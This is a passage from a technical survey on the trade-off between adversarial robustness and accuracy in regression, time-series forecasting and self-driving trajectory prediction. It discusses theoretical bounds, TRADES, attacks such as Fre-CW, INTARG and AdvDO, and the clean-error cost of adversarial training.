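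The inequality limits what one model can do, so it doesn't show by itself that a trade-off exists. Robustness requires giving up accuracy if every nearly optimal model is sharp, but a nearly optimal model that is smooth can be both accurate and robust. Whether such a model exists depends on the data, which Yang and colleagues studied for images by measuring the distances between classes. A similar inequality holds for classifiers, so sharpness causes the same difficulty in classification as in regression.

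For linear regression with equal variances and an ℓ2 attack, Bahmani derives a threshold of about σ/‖θ₀‖. If the attack budget is well above this threshold, no model can keep its robust risk close to the noise level unless the inputs predict little of the output. In the Gaussian example, the threshold and the budget are both 0.5, and the best robust risk is about three times the noise variance. For ℓ∞ attacks, the threshold also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, it would be about 55 times smaller than with one.

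Bahmani also applies the inequality to powers of a linear function, such as (xᵀθ)³. The paper's introduction suggests that higher powers make robustness harder, but the explicit threshold later in the paper is strictest for low powers. The effect of nonlinearity is therefore unclear.

### Flexible models and the problem of fixed labels

Statisticians call a training method consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, which is possible with a flexible model such as a large neural network. Imaizumi (2023) proves in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* that ordinary adversarial training is not always consistent. For some combinations of true function, noise and budget, its clean error stays above a fixed level at least half the time, regardless of the number of examples or the network design.

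The cause is that training moves the input but not the label. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true output equals the input, and the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5. The attacker can move the input by up to 0.1. For a line with slope a that passes through the correct value at the centre, the average loss under attack is:

0.25 + (1 − a)²/12 + 0.1a + 0.01a²

The true line has a = 1 and a loss of 0.36. The loss is lowest at a = 0.36, where it is 0.32. Adversarial training therefore fits a much flatter line, which predicts 0.68 at the right-hand end instead of 1. More data would not fix this, because the fitted slope would converge to 0.36 rather than 1.

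Imaizumi's remedy is to move the label along with the input:

1. Estimate the true function from the training data with a simpler method, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest examples. Call this estimate Ŷ.
2. For each training input, find the altered input x′ where the network's output f(x′) is furthest from Ŷ(x′).
3. Adjust the network to reduce (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² and repeat from the second step.

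With this change, the network's worst error over all inputs goes to zero at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, as the data grow. In the example, the true line would now have almost no loss, because Ŷ rises by about 0.1 when the input does. The idea resembles robust self-training, which also takes labels from a normally trained model.

Imaizumi's remedy restores clean accuracy, but it gives up some robustness if y stays fixed during an attack. In that case, the true line has a robust loss of 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the flat line. The method does protect against networks that are accurate on average but badly wrong in small regions that an attacker could find.

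The guarantee is also weak when there are many input variables. The error bound includes a factor of h⁻ᵈ, where h is the budget used in training and d is the number of input variables. With a budget of 0.1 and ten variables, that factor is ten billion. Nearest-neighbour averages are also inaccurate in high dimensions, so the corrected labels might not be accurate enough to help.

### How fast robust error can fall

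Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, work out how quickly any method can reduce robust error in the worst case. They compare the prediction for the altered input with the true function at the original one, which leaves out the noise. Their result depends on the smoothness s of the true function. If s is at most 1, changing the input by t changes the output by at most a constant times tˢ. Higher values mean that the function also has smooth derivatives. With n training examples and d inputs, the best achievable squared error under attack is of the order of:

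ε^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term is how much an attack can change the true function's value, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the usual clean error, which falls as data are added.

With s = 1, two inputs and a budget of 0.05, the attack term is 0.0025, ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples the clean term is 0.01, so the attack hardly matters. With a million examples the clean term is 0.001, and the attack causes most of the error. More data lowers the error under attack, but it also means that smaller attacks make a noticeable difference to that error.

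The upper limit rests on a simple inequality. For squared error, the error under attack is at most

2 · (model's error at the altered input)² + 2 · (change in the true function)²

Only the first part depends on the model, and it is small if the model is accurate everywhere, but accuracy on average isn't enough. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that is wrong only at isolated points, but these are so close together that the attacker can always reach one. Its clean error is as low as any estimator's, but its error under attack never falls.

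It follows that a model whose worst error over all inputs is nearly optimal is also nearly optimal under attack, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For functions of limited sharpness, the trade-off affects error only by constant factors. This agrees with Dohmatob and Scetbon's result, in which accuracy and robustness conflict seriously only if the true function gets ever sharper as inputs are added.

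Peng and Yang's own method divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each, using the examples within a certain distance. The usual distance is optimal for small attacks. For large attacks, they increase the distance in proportion to the attack budget. A second version takes its settings from the data, without knowing the smoothness or the budget, and loses at most a logarithmic factor. They leave open whether adversarial training can do as well.

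### TRADES for numerical outputs

To use TRADES for regression, one replaces the KL divergence in its penalty with a squared difference:

(f(x) − y)² + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(x + δ) − f(x))²

As with the KL divergence, the attack needs a small random push to get started.

For a linear model, the largest change in the output is ε‖θ‖∗, so the penalty is βε²‖θ‖∗². Against an ℓ2 attack, TRADES is therefore exactly ridge regression with a penalty of βε². In the Gaussian example it shrinks the weights to 1/(1 + 0.25β) of their true size:

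| β | Length of the weights | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The value usually recommended for CIFAR-10, β = 6, which *SORA* (2026) still uses for TRADES, would be a bad choice here because it more than doubles the clean risk and leaves the robust risk the same as with no defence. Dohmatob and Scetbon's results imply something similar for linear regression in general. With β = 1, TRADES gives their near-optimal weights for any attack norm. If a user sets a stricter limit on clean risk, the near-optimal weights correspond to some β between 0 and 1. Values above 1 can therefore improve robust risk by at most a constant factor.

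Peng and Yang give a reason to expect β = 1 to work for nonlinear models too. Let T be the TRADES loss with β = 1, averaged over all possible examples, minus the noise variance. Let A be the average squared error under attack, measured against the true function as before. They prove that:

T/5 ≤ A ≤ 2T

The upper limit holds because the error under attack is the clean error plus the change in the model's output, and the square of a sum of two terms is at most twice the sum of their squares. The lower limit holds because the attacker may leave the input unchanged, so the clean part of T is at most A. The change in the output is the difference between two errors, each no larger than the worst one, so the other part of T is at most 4A. Lowering T far enough therefore guarantees a low robust error. TRADES is better justified in regression than in classification, where Zhang and colleagues had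 to drop part of their bound to get a usable loss. However, the guarantee only bounds the size of the error, and the two limits differ by a factor of ten, so a different β could still do better on a given problem.

There is much less experimental evidence for regression than for images. Pang and colleagues tested TRADES with squared error, but on image classifiers. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* calls adversarial robustness in regression "scarcely investigated". *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) uses a theory of when minimising one loss also minimises another to derive other training losses for adversarial regression, and reports favourable experimental results.

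The closest early relative of TRADES for neural regression is Nguyen and Raff's defence, which came out shortly before it. Both add a penalty on changes in the output to the clean loss, but Nguyen and Raff's averages over random alterations of the input instead of searching for the worst one. This avoids running an attack during training, but the penalty can be far too weak. For a linear model with 384 equal weights and an ℓ∞ budget, the average squared change in the output under random alterations is 1,152 times smaller than the worst one. A larger penalty weight could make up for the difference in size, but the penalty would still favour ridge-like weights, while defending against an ℓ∞ attack calls for lasso-like ones.

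Nguyen and Raff tested their defence on five public datasets, including house prices, the position of CT scan slices in the body and the wear of a ship's gas turbine. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs, and report that it resisted attacks better than earlier defences.

Their final version also allows for legitimate changes in the output, which TRADES penalises. For each training example, it finds the nearest other example and measures how much their true outputs differ. If two similar houses sold for $300,000 and $310,000, the penalty ignores changes of up to $10,000 in the prediction for the first house. The method also limits the random alterations to a multiple of the distance between the two examples. This should reduce the flattening that fixed labels cause, provided the difference between neighbours reflects the true function and not mainly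 noise.

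## Time-series forecasting under attack

A forecasting model takes recent values of one or more series, such as the last 96 hours of electricity demand, and predicts the values that come next. An attacker alters the past readings that the model receives, either of the target series or of other inputs. Demand forecasts usually rely on weather data, and *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers attackers who alter such external inputs. Some attackers know the model completely, while others can only send it queries, as a customer of a cloud forecasting service could.

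Some attackers only want the forecast to be wrong. Others steer it towards a chosen value, which could lead a grid operator to buy far too much power. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, set the attacker's target by multiplying the model's own forecast by a constant and adding an offset. Multiplying by 2 doubles the forecast, multiplying by −1 turns it upside down, and a steadily growing offset adds a false trend. PGD then changes the inputs to bring the forecast closer to this target.

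An attacker on live data doesn't yet know the true future values. So when Zhang and colleagues only want to raise the error, they push the output away from the model's forecast on the unaltered input. If that forecast was poor, the attack can move the output closer to the true values.

### The size of an alteration

Series come in different units, so researchers scale the perturbation budget to the data, but their rules allow very different changes. An hourly demand series might range from 200 to 1,000 kW, with a standard deviation of 200 kW. On that series, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) would let the attacker change any reading by up to 500 kW, half the largest past value. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows changes of up to 0.25 on normalised data, or 50 kW if normalising means dividing by the standard deviation. *INTARG* (Kirman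 Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) rescales the data to run from 0 to 1 and uses budgets of 0.05 to 0.15, or 40 to 120 kW.

Zhang and colleagues limit the share of readings that change and cap each change at ε times the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so this cap doesn't put series on a common scale unless they are standardised first. With ε = 0.25, the cap in the example is 10,000 kW. If the same data were in megawatts, the cap would be 0.01 MW, or 10 kW.

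Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, let the attacker alter the readings as long as an anomaly detector is not triggered, rather than setting a fixed limit on the size of the changes. The detector's threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, which was four or five a month in one experiment. This limit is closer to what constrains a real attacker, but it makes results from different systems hard to compare.

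### Does the true future change too?

As in regression, an attacker who falsifies a reading doesn't change the true answer, but a real change in the measured quantity may. In forecasting, real changes in the past often carry over into the future. For example, if today really is five degrees warmer, tomorrow will probably be warmer too.

Suppose each value of a series is 0.8 times the previous one plus normally distributed noise, and the series has variance 1. The most accurate forecaster multiplies the latest reading by 0.8. If an attacker can falsify that reading by up to 0.5, adversarial training with the true future value as the target lowers the multiplier to 0.5. The table gives both forecasters' average squared error under the worst-case attack.

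| Forecaster | Unaltered data | False reading | Real change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × latest reading | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 × latest reading | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The second forecaster handles false readings better, but when the change is real, it reacts too little, and its error is 75% higher than the ordinary forecaster's.

Training a model to predict the unaltered future is therefore justified when sensors are faulty or someone falsifies the data on its way to the model. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target fixed for this reason and leaves changes in the physical process out of its tests. *SIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning large forecasting models, similarly restricts its adversarial alterations to ones that "do not alter core semantics", though it can be hard to tell which alterations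 meet that condition.

The justification fails when the attacker changes real behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who invests in other stock indices to mislead the forecast for one stock. Those trades move real prices and may change the target stock's future, but the paper's training method still treats the unaltered future as correct. The same problem arises when a car actually drives differently, but not when a sensor misreports its position. Imaizumi's remedy for regression, moving the label along with the input, would apply here, but it needs a good estimate of how the future responds.

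### An attack through related series

Liu and colleagues' paper is the early result on both attacking and defending forecasters that read several series at once. Their model, DeepVAR, predicts a probability distribution for each of ten series. The attacker may not touch the target series and may alter only κ of the other nine. The deterministic attack has three steps:

1. Run PGD on the whole input to bring the target's forecast close to half or double its clean value.
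2. Add up the absolute changes in each series.
3. Keep the changes in the κ series with the largest totals and undo the rest.

A probabilistic version of the attack learns a distribution of alterations, including the probability of altering each series, so that it alters at most κ series on average. It is differentiable, so a forecaster can train against it.

Liu and colleagues measure error mainly by weighted quantile loss (wQL), which scores predicted quantiles relative to the size of the true values. If the true value is 100, a predicted 90% quantile of 80 gives a loss of 0.36, because the truth should rarely exceed that quantile, while a prediction of 120 gives a loss of only 0.04. On electricity data, the deterministic attack raised wQL from 0.285 to 0.341 by altering one series and to 0.577 by altering five. The probabilistic attack on five series raised it from 0.291 to 0.914. These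 effects are large, but the attack budget of half the largest past value allows noticeable changes to the data.

Their "mini-max" defence trains DeepVAR against a learned attacker. Training alternates between updating the attacker's parameters to increase the squared forecast error and updating the forecaster's parameters to give the true future a higher probability after the attack. PGD runs a new search for each input, whereas this attacker learns one rule for generating alterations. It is trained without information about which series the eventual attack will target.

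The table compares wQL with no defence and with the mini-max defence. The attacks may alter all nine non-target series (eight on Traffic, which has two targets). The clean figures come from the deterministic runs.

| Dataset | Clean | Deterministic attack | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (road occupancy) | 0.228 → 0.184 | 0.464 → 0.197 | 0.408 → 0.191 |
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.215 | 0.828 → 0.750 | 1.032 → 0.647 |
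| Taxi (New York rides) | 1.214 → 1.045 | 2.561 → 2.237 | 2.482 → 1.492 |
| Wiki (page views) | 0.165 → 0.233 | 0.628 → 0.219 | 0.846 → 0.291 |

Clean error fell by 14% to 25% on three datasets and rose by 42% on Wiki. Neither result is very reliable, because the tests measure error on only one or two series at one or two time steps, and the reported error margins are wide. On Wiki, for example, the error rose from 0.165 ± 0.059 to 0.233 ± 0.119.

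Much of the apparent gain from adversarial training may be a general benefit of noisy training data. Training on randomly perturbed inputs, with no attacker, gave a clean wQL of 0.157 on Traffic and 0.087 on Wiki, much better than either column of the table. Smoothing the forecasts as well lowered both figures slightly further. Compared with random noise, mini-max training raised clean error on Traffic and Wiki and lowered it on the other two datasets.

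Whether the defence works can depend on the error measure. Under the deterministic attack on nine electricity series, mini-max training lowered wQL but raised the average percentage error of the mean forecast from 101% to 125%, so the undefended model would have been better for a user who needs a single number.

### Large pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of series and forecast new ones without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them on eight datasets, giving each model the last 128 readings. They averaged the results over 16 attack budgets, with ε and the share of altered readings each ranging from 0.25 to 1. PGD needs gradients, which Chronos and TabPFN-TS don't usefully provide because they convert readings into discrete categories. The researchers also attacked all six models with SimBA, which tries random changes and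 keeps those that work.

The table shows how much the error rose, as a multiple of the clean error, from the least to the most affected dataset.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |

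TimeMoE looks robust under PGD, which uses the model's gradients, but SimBA, which doesn't, did more damage to it on every dataset. An attack without gradients should not beat one with full access to the model, so TimeMoE probably has misleading gradients like those Athalye and colleagues found in image defences. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is TimeMoE's gating mechanism, which sends each input to only some parts of the network.

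Steering also worked best on TimesFM. PGD closed 58% to 80% of the distance to targets that changed the whole forecast, such as doubling it or adding a trend, but only 27% to 47% when the target changed just one part. Attempts to shift part of UniTS's forecast left it further from the target than before.

Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because TimesFM is the most accurate model overall and by far the most vulnerable to PGD. UniTS is a counterexample. Its clean error was equal to or lower than TimesFM's on four of the eight datasets, and it was much more robust. Zhang and colleagues also found that extending the input from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy but raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. However, the attacker altered half the readings in both cases, which meant changing 256 readings instead of 64. The study tested no defence,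 so it can't show how much accuracy any one model would lose by being made more robust.

*TS-Fault* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faulty data. Among 21 forecasters, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54), and the third most accurate, iTransformer, was the least robust. But the robustness ranking uses the relative rise in error, which counts against accurate models. A forecaster whose error goes from 0.2 to 0.4 ranks below one whose error goes from 0.5 to 0.75, although its error during the fault is still lower.

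### Fre-CW and INTARG

Two recent attacks matter here mainly because any robust forecaster will have to withstand them. Fre-CW, by Feng and colleagues, steers forecasts towards a target by adapting Carlini and Wagner's attack, which optimises the altered input directly instead of following the sign of the gradient. Fre-CW adds a loss term that compares frequencies as well as individual values, so the altered series keeps its usual cycles and the forecast takes on the target's cycles.

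The attacks tried to push forecasts towards the true future values raised by 10%, a target a real attacker wouldn't know. For PatchTST, a transformer model, on electricity-transformer data recorded every 15 minutes (ETTm1), the mean absolute distance between forecast and target was 0.358 without an attack, 0.262 under PGD and 0.198 under Fre-CW. Fre-CW brought forecasts closest to the target on all six datasets and for both forecasters tested. A defence tested only against PGD could therefore look more resistant to targeted attacks than it is.

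Fre-CW isn't clearly better than PGD at simply raising the error. It raised the error more than PGD on one of two datasets and less on the other, although Feng and colleagues say that it did better on both. PGD raised the mean squared error by 50% and 68% in these tests. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) used the same kind of data but other forecasters and attack settings. In its tests, PGD raised the mean squared error by only 3% on average, and the strongest attack by 6.5%.

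INTARG attacks a forecaster that runs on a live stream of household power data. The forecaster predicts one step ahead and gives an interval that should contain the true value. INTARG alters the input only when this interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that it causes up to 2.42 times the error of an attack that ignores the intervals.

This figure probably overstates the damage. The paper treats wide intervals as a sign of confidence, but they normally indicate uncertainty, so INTARG attacks when the forecaster is least certain. The paper then measures error only at those moments, which would have been hard to forecast anyway, and doesn't report the clean error there. On one dataset, tripling the budget of a one-step attack raised INTARG's error only from 0.253 to 0.297, but doubled the unselective attack's error from 0.117 to 0.237. We would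 expect this if much of INTARG's error did not come from the attack.

### Clean error after adversarial training

In the largest comparison, Windmann and colleagues trained five kinds of forecaster on four datasets, with and without PGD, using three random seeds. Adversarial training lowered the clean mean squared error in 36 of the 60 resulting pairs, raised it in 21 and left it unchanged in 3. The changes ranged from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%. The last column shows the change in the ratio of error under the worst simulated sensor fault to clean error.

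| Dataset | Average change in clean error | Pairs with lower / equal / higher clean error | Change in fault ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | +0.7% | 5 / 2 / 8 | −0.22 |
| Wind turbine power | −1.4% | 13 / 0 / 2 | −0.07 |
| Transformer station (ETTh1) | −1.1% | 7 / 1 / 7 | 0.00 |
| San Francisco traffic | −2.5% | 11 / 0 / 4 | +0.02 |

Robustness to faults improved on the first two datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. But Windmann and colleagues never attacked the trained models, so nobody knows how well they resist an adversary. They also chose each model's settings by its clean validation error. If those settings included the attack budget, the procedure would have favoured weak attacks.

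Anand and Pappas trained SpaceTime, a state-space forecaster, on clean data and then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs, with the unaltered future as the target. The table gives the mean absolute error before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one customer | 48.2 → 46.4 | not reported → 224.9 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
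| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

The usual trade-off appears only on the traffic data, where clean error rose 6% and attacked error fell 5%. On river flow, the model became more accurate but also more sensitive to the attack, which added 1.4 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.8 afterwards. On births, the attack added about 1 both before and after. Anand and Pappas attribute the better clean results to less overfitting. Extra training on clean data might have improved them as much, but they didn't test that. Their electricity results are also limited to 50 test windows.

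Together with Liu and colleagues' four datasets, these studies give twelve comparisons by dataset. Clean error was lower after adversarial training in nine of them and higher in three. The list isn't complete, since Krishan and colleagues also tested adversarial training on forecasters in 2024. The twelve comparisons also aren't independent, because all three groups used San Francisco traffic data. On that data, clean error fell by 20% in one study and 2.5% in another, and rose by 6% in the third. Still, none of the increases is close to the one on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training roughly triples clean error.

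One likely reason is that forecasting models often have little training data relative to their size. In linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training with small and moderate perturbation budgets lowers clean error when examples are scarce. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) offers the same explanation for a time-series classifier whose clean accuracy rose 0.4% after adversarial fine-tuning.

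The other likely reason is that the attacks were weak, so the model needed to change little to resist them. Anand and Pappas also tried an attack that doesn't use the forecaster and only scales the past readings up or down as far as the detector allows. Against the original births model, it raised the error to 922, compared with 380 for PGD under the same detector. Training against alterations that strong might well have reduced clean accuracy.

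## Trajectory forecasting: the attacks and the cost of plain adversarial training

A self-driving car needs to predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go before it can plan its own path. A trajectory forecaster takes their positions over the last few seconds, often with a map of the lanes, and predicts their positions over the next few. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset of city driving, the model gets four past positions, half a second apart, and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds.

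A car approaching a junction may turn or drive straight on, and its past positions often don't show which. Many forecasters therefore output several possible paths. Suppose the car drives straight on and the model has made two forecasts for the next three seconds:

| Forecast | Distance from the true position after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.5 m, 1 m, 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
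| Left turn | 2 m, 7 m, 15 m | 8 m | 15 m |

Best-of-K scoring lets the model make K forecasts and counts only the closest. Here the best-of-2 ADE is 1 m, even if the model considered the left turn far more likely. This avoids penalising a model for listing a turn that was possible but didn't happen. It is also generous, because the car's planner has no way to identify the closest forecast in advance. An attack that makes four out of five forecasts worse may not change the best-of-5 error.

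Another common measure is the miss rate, which is the share of road users for whom the forecasts stray too far from the true path, typically by more than 2 metres. The off-road rate, also common, is the share of predicted paths that leave the drivable area.

### Deceiving a forecaster by driving

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that needs no access to the self-driving car's sensors. The attacker drives near the car along a slightly altered version of a normal path, which makes the car's forecaster mispredict where the attacker will go next.

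The attack may move each position by at most 1 metre. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on either side. The car's speed, its acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. The attack uses up to 100 steps of PGD to search for a path. Whenever the altered path exceeds a limit, the attack shrinks all the changes by the same factor until the path is within every limit.

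The attacker can maximise ADE or FDE, or push the forecast in a chosen direction, for instance to fake a lane change. The table shows how attacks affect the ADE of three forecasters on ApolloScape, a dataset of city traffic. Each model sees three seconds and predicts the next three, and the table uses only one forecast per model.

| Model | ADE without attack | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 m | 7.11 m |
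| GRIP++ | 1.97 m | 7.14 m |
| FQA | 2.37 m | 5.64 m |

Of the three models, FQA is the least accurate on clean data and the most accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it. Trajectron++ also uses speed and other features computed from the positions, all of which the attacker can influence. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

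An attack limited to 0.2 metres still raised ADE on ApolloScape by 86%. ADE rose by 239% when the altered path had to spoil a single forecast, but by only 142% when it had to spoil every forecast over three seconds. Even so, one sustained attack with a limit of 0.5 metres made the forecaster wrongly predict that a car alongside would cross the self-driving car's path. In response, the planner braked at 12 m/s², harder than its own limit for normal driving.

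Even a well-designed network can make errors this large. Suppose a forecaster assumes constant speed and, as in nuScenes, sees four positions covering 1.5 seconds. An attacker who shifts the oldest position back by 1 metre and the newest forward by 1 metre adds 2/1.5 = 1.33 m/s to the apparent speed. After six seconds the forecast is 1 + 6 × 1.33 = 9 metres too far ahead, and the average shift over the forecast is 5.3 metres. A model can only avoid this by reacting less to recent motion, which is also its best evidence about the future. The same conflict appeared in the time-series example, where adversarial training lowered the weight on the latest reading.

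### Keeping the altered path drivable

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, found that about a tenth of the paths that Zhang and colleagues' attack produced on nuScenes turned more sharply than a car can. The attack's limits on motion were too loose because they came from the dataset's statistics, and acceleration estimated from two positions per second is very rough. The highest acceleration estimated from nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach.

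AdvDO alters what a driver controls, which is the acceleration a and the curvature κ of the path, and computes the positions from those. It uses the kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplified description of a car. With speed v, heading θ and a short time step Δt:

new speed = v + a · Δt

new heading = θ + v · κ · Δt

new position = old position + v · (cos θ, sin θ) · Δt

For example, a car that drives at 10 m/s along a circle of radius 100 metres (κ = 0.01) for half a second turns by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. This change in heading moves it about 25 centimetres sideways over the next half second. AdvDO fits a denser, drivable path through the recorded positions. It then runs PGD on the controls, keeps them within a real car's limits, and adds penalties for straying more than 1 metre and for coming close to other vehicles.

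The table gives the results for AgentFormer, a transformer that uses the map, on 150 nuScenes scenes.

| Attack | ADE | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.34 m | 34.3% | 6.6% |
| The same attack with realistic limits | 1.88 m | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| AdvDO, current position and motion unchanged | 2.23 m | 34.5% | 6.3% |
| AdvDO | 3.39 m | 44.0% | 10.4% |

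Realistic limits removed nine-tenths of the earlier attack's effect on ADE, but AdvDO found drivable paths that did far more damage. So a weak result from one attack is poor evidence that realistic attacks are harmless. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of AdvDO's paths and, on average, judged that only about two broke traffic rules.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues also connected the forecaster to two simple planners that revised their plans every half second. The attack caused collisions in 7 of 150 scenes with one planner and 12 with the other. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake or swerve, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

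### What adversarial training costs

The best figures for plain adversarial training come from papers that used it as a baseline for their own methods. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained AgentFormer and an older model, Social-GAN, on nuScenes and scored the best of five forecasts. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained LaneGCN, a network that represents the lane map as a graph, on ApolloScape and on two datasets of American city driving, Argoverse 1 and 2. The table compares ADE after normal training and after adversarial training.

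| Model and data | Budget | Clean ADE | Change | ADE under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | 0.5 m | 1.86 → 2.52 m | +35% | 5.09 → 3.81 m | −25% |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1 m | 1.86 → 2.56 m | +38% | 8.57 → 6.81 m | −21% |
| Social-GAN, nuScenes | 0.5 m | 4.80 → 6.43 m | +34% | 10.52 → 8.34 m | −21% |
| LaneGCN, Argoverse 1 | 1 m | 1.43 → 1.67 m | +17% | 5.17 → 3.79 m | −27% |
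| LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 1 m | 0.79 → 1.06 m | +34% | 4.52 → 3.67 m | −19% |
| LaneGCN, ApolloScape | 1 m | 1.78 → 1.87 m | +5% | 3.93 → 3.68 m | −6% |

Clean error rose in every case, unlike in the time-series studies, where it fell on most datasets. With an attack budget of 0.5 metres, adversarial training raised AgentFormer's clean error by 0.66 metres and cut its error under attack by 1.28 metres. If every metre of error counts equally, adversarial training lowers AgentFormer's average error only when attackers alter more than about 34% of the paths. The threshold is 15% for LaneGCN on Argoverse 1 and 43% for Social-GAN. Attacks are very unlikely to be that common on real roads.

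The LaneGCN figures are less certain than they look. Jiao and colleagues give the undefended model's clean error on Argoverse 1 as 1.43 metres in one table and 1.32 in another. With the lower figure, the increase would be 27%. The adversarial results are also averages over models trained against three different attacks, and the error depended heavily on which attack was used in training. Under an attack on ADE, it was 3.76 metres after training against the same attack, 4.28 after training against sideways attacks, and 3.33 after training against attacks along the direction of travel. Training against attacks along the direction of travel probably worked best because most of the error lies in that direction.

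AdvDO also reports the miss rate. It compares a normally trained AgentFormer with two adversarially trained versions, one using Zhang and colleagues' attack and the other using AdvDO's own.

| Training | Clean miss rate | Clean off-road rate | Miss rate, Zhang and colleagues' attack | Miss rate, AdvDO attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.2% | 4.7% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| On Zhang and colleagues' attack | 37.8% | 10.2% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
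| On AdvDO's attack | 35.1% | 8.1% | 36.8% | 36.4% |

Training on the older attack made the model worse even against that attack, raising its ADE from 2.34 to 2.72 metres. Cao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that unrealistic training paths caused this. Training on AdvDO's drivable paths did less harm and protected the model against AdvDO, but the model still did worse than the undefended one against the weaker attack.

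Cao, Xu and colleagues found the same problem. The attack behind their main results limits how far each position moves but not speed or acceleration. When they tested the same models with Zhang and colleagues' more restricted and more realistic attack, plain adversarial training raised the error in five of six comparisons. With a budget of 0.5 metres, AgentFormer's ADE under attack was 2.62 metres after normal training and 2.86 after adversarial training. The attack added 0.34 metres of error instead of 0.76, so the model had become less sensitive, but its error without an attack had risen by 0.66 metres, which more than cancelled the gain.

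The fixed training target probably contributes to this, and it is also a problem in regression and time-series forecasting. A real lane change begins with a small sideways drift, so a model trained not to respond to any drift of less than a metre will be slower to detect real lane changes.

### Metres and accuracy points

In relative terms, adversarial training raised clean error much more in the matched CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared than in AgentFormer. The CIFAR-10 networks lost an average of 7.9 points of accuracy, which roughly tripled the ordinary networks' error of about 4%, while AgentFormer's error rose by 35%. The 35% and the 7.9 points can't be compared directly, because the first is a relative increase in an average distance and the second is a difference between two shares of images.

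Even that comparison means little because forecasts, unlike labels, can be wrong by different amounts, such as 10 centimetres or 10 metres. The average error doesn't show whether every forecast got slightly worse or a few became useless. The direction of the error also matters. According to Jiao and colleagues, a sideways deviation of 0.3 metres can be enough to enter the next lane on a local road in the United States, while the same error along the lane usually matters much less.

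The miss rate seems closer to classification error because it is also a share of cases. AdvDO's increases of 9.6 and 6.9 points are similar in size to the loss on CIFAR-10. However, the miss rate depends on the distance limit and on how many forecasts the model may make. With a limit of 2 metres, an error that grows from 1.9 to 2.1 metres turns a hit into a miss, while one that grows from 3 to 30 metres doesn't affect the miss rate. The attack budgets can't be equated either, since there is no known way to convert 8/255 of a pixel's range into metres of driving.

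The studies that measured this loss of clean accuracy were published in 2022 and 2023 and used forecasters designed in 2021 or earlier. The later studies below test attacks on models without adversarial training, so they show how vulnerable forecasters are but not how much clean accuracy a newer one would lose if trained adversarially.

### Attacks that also plan the future path

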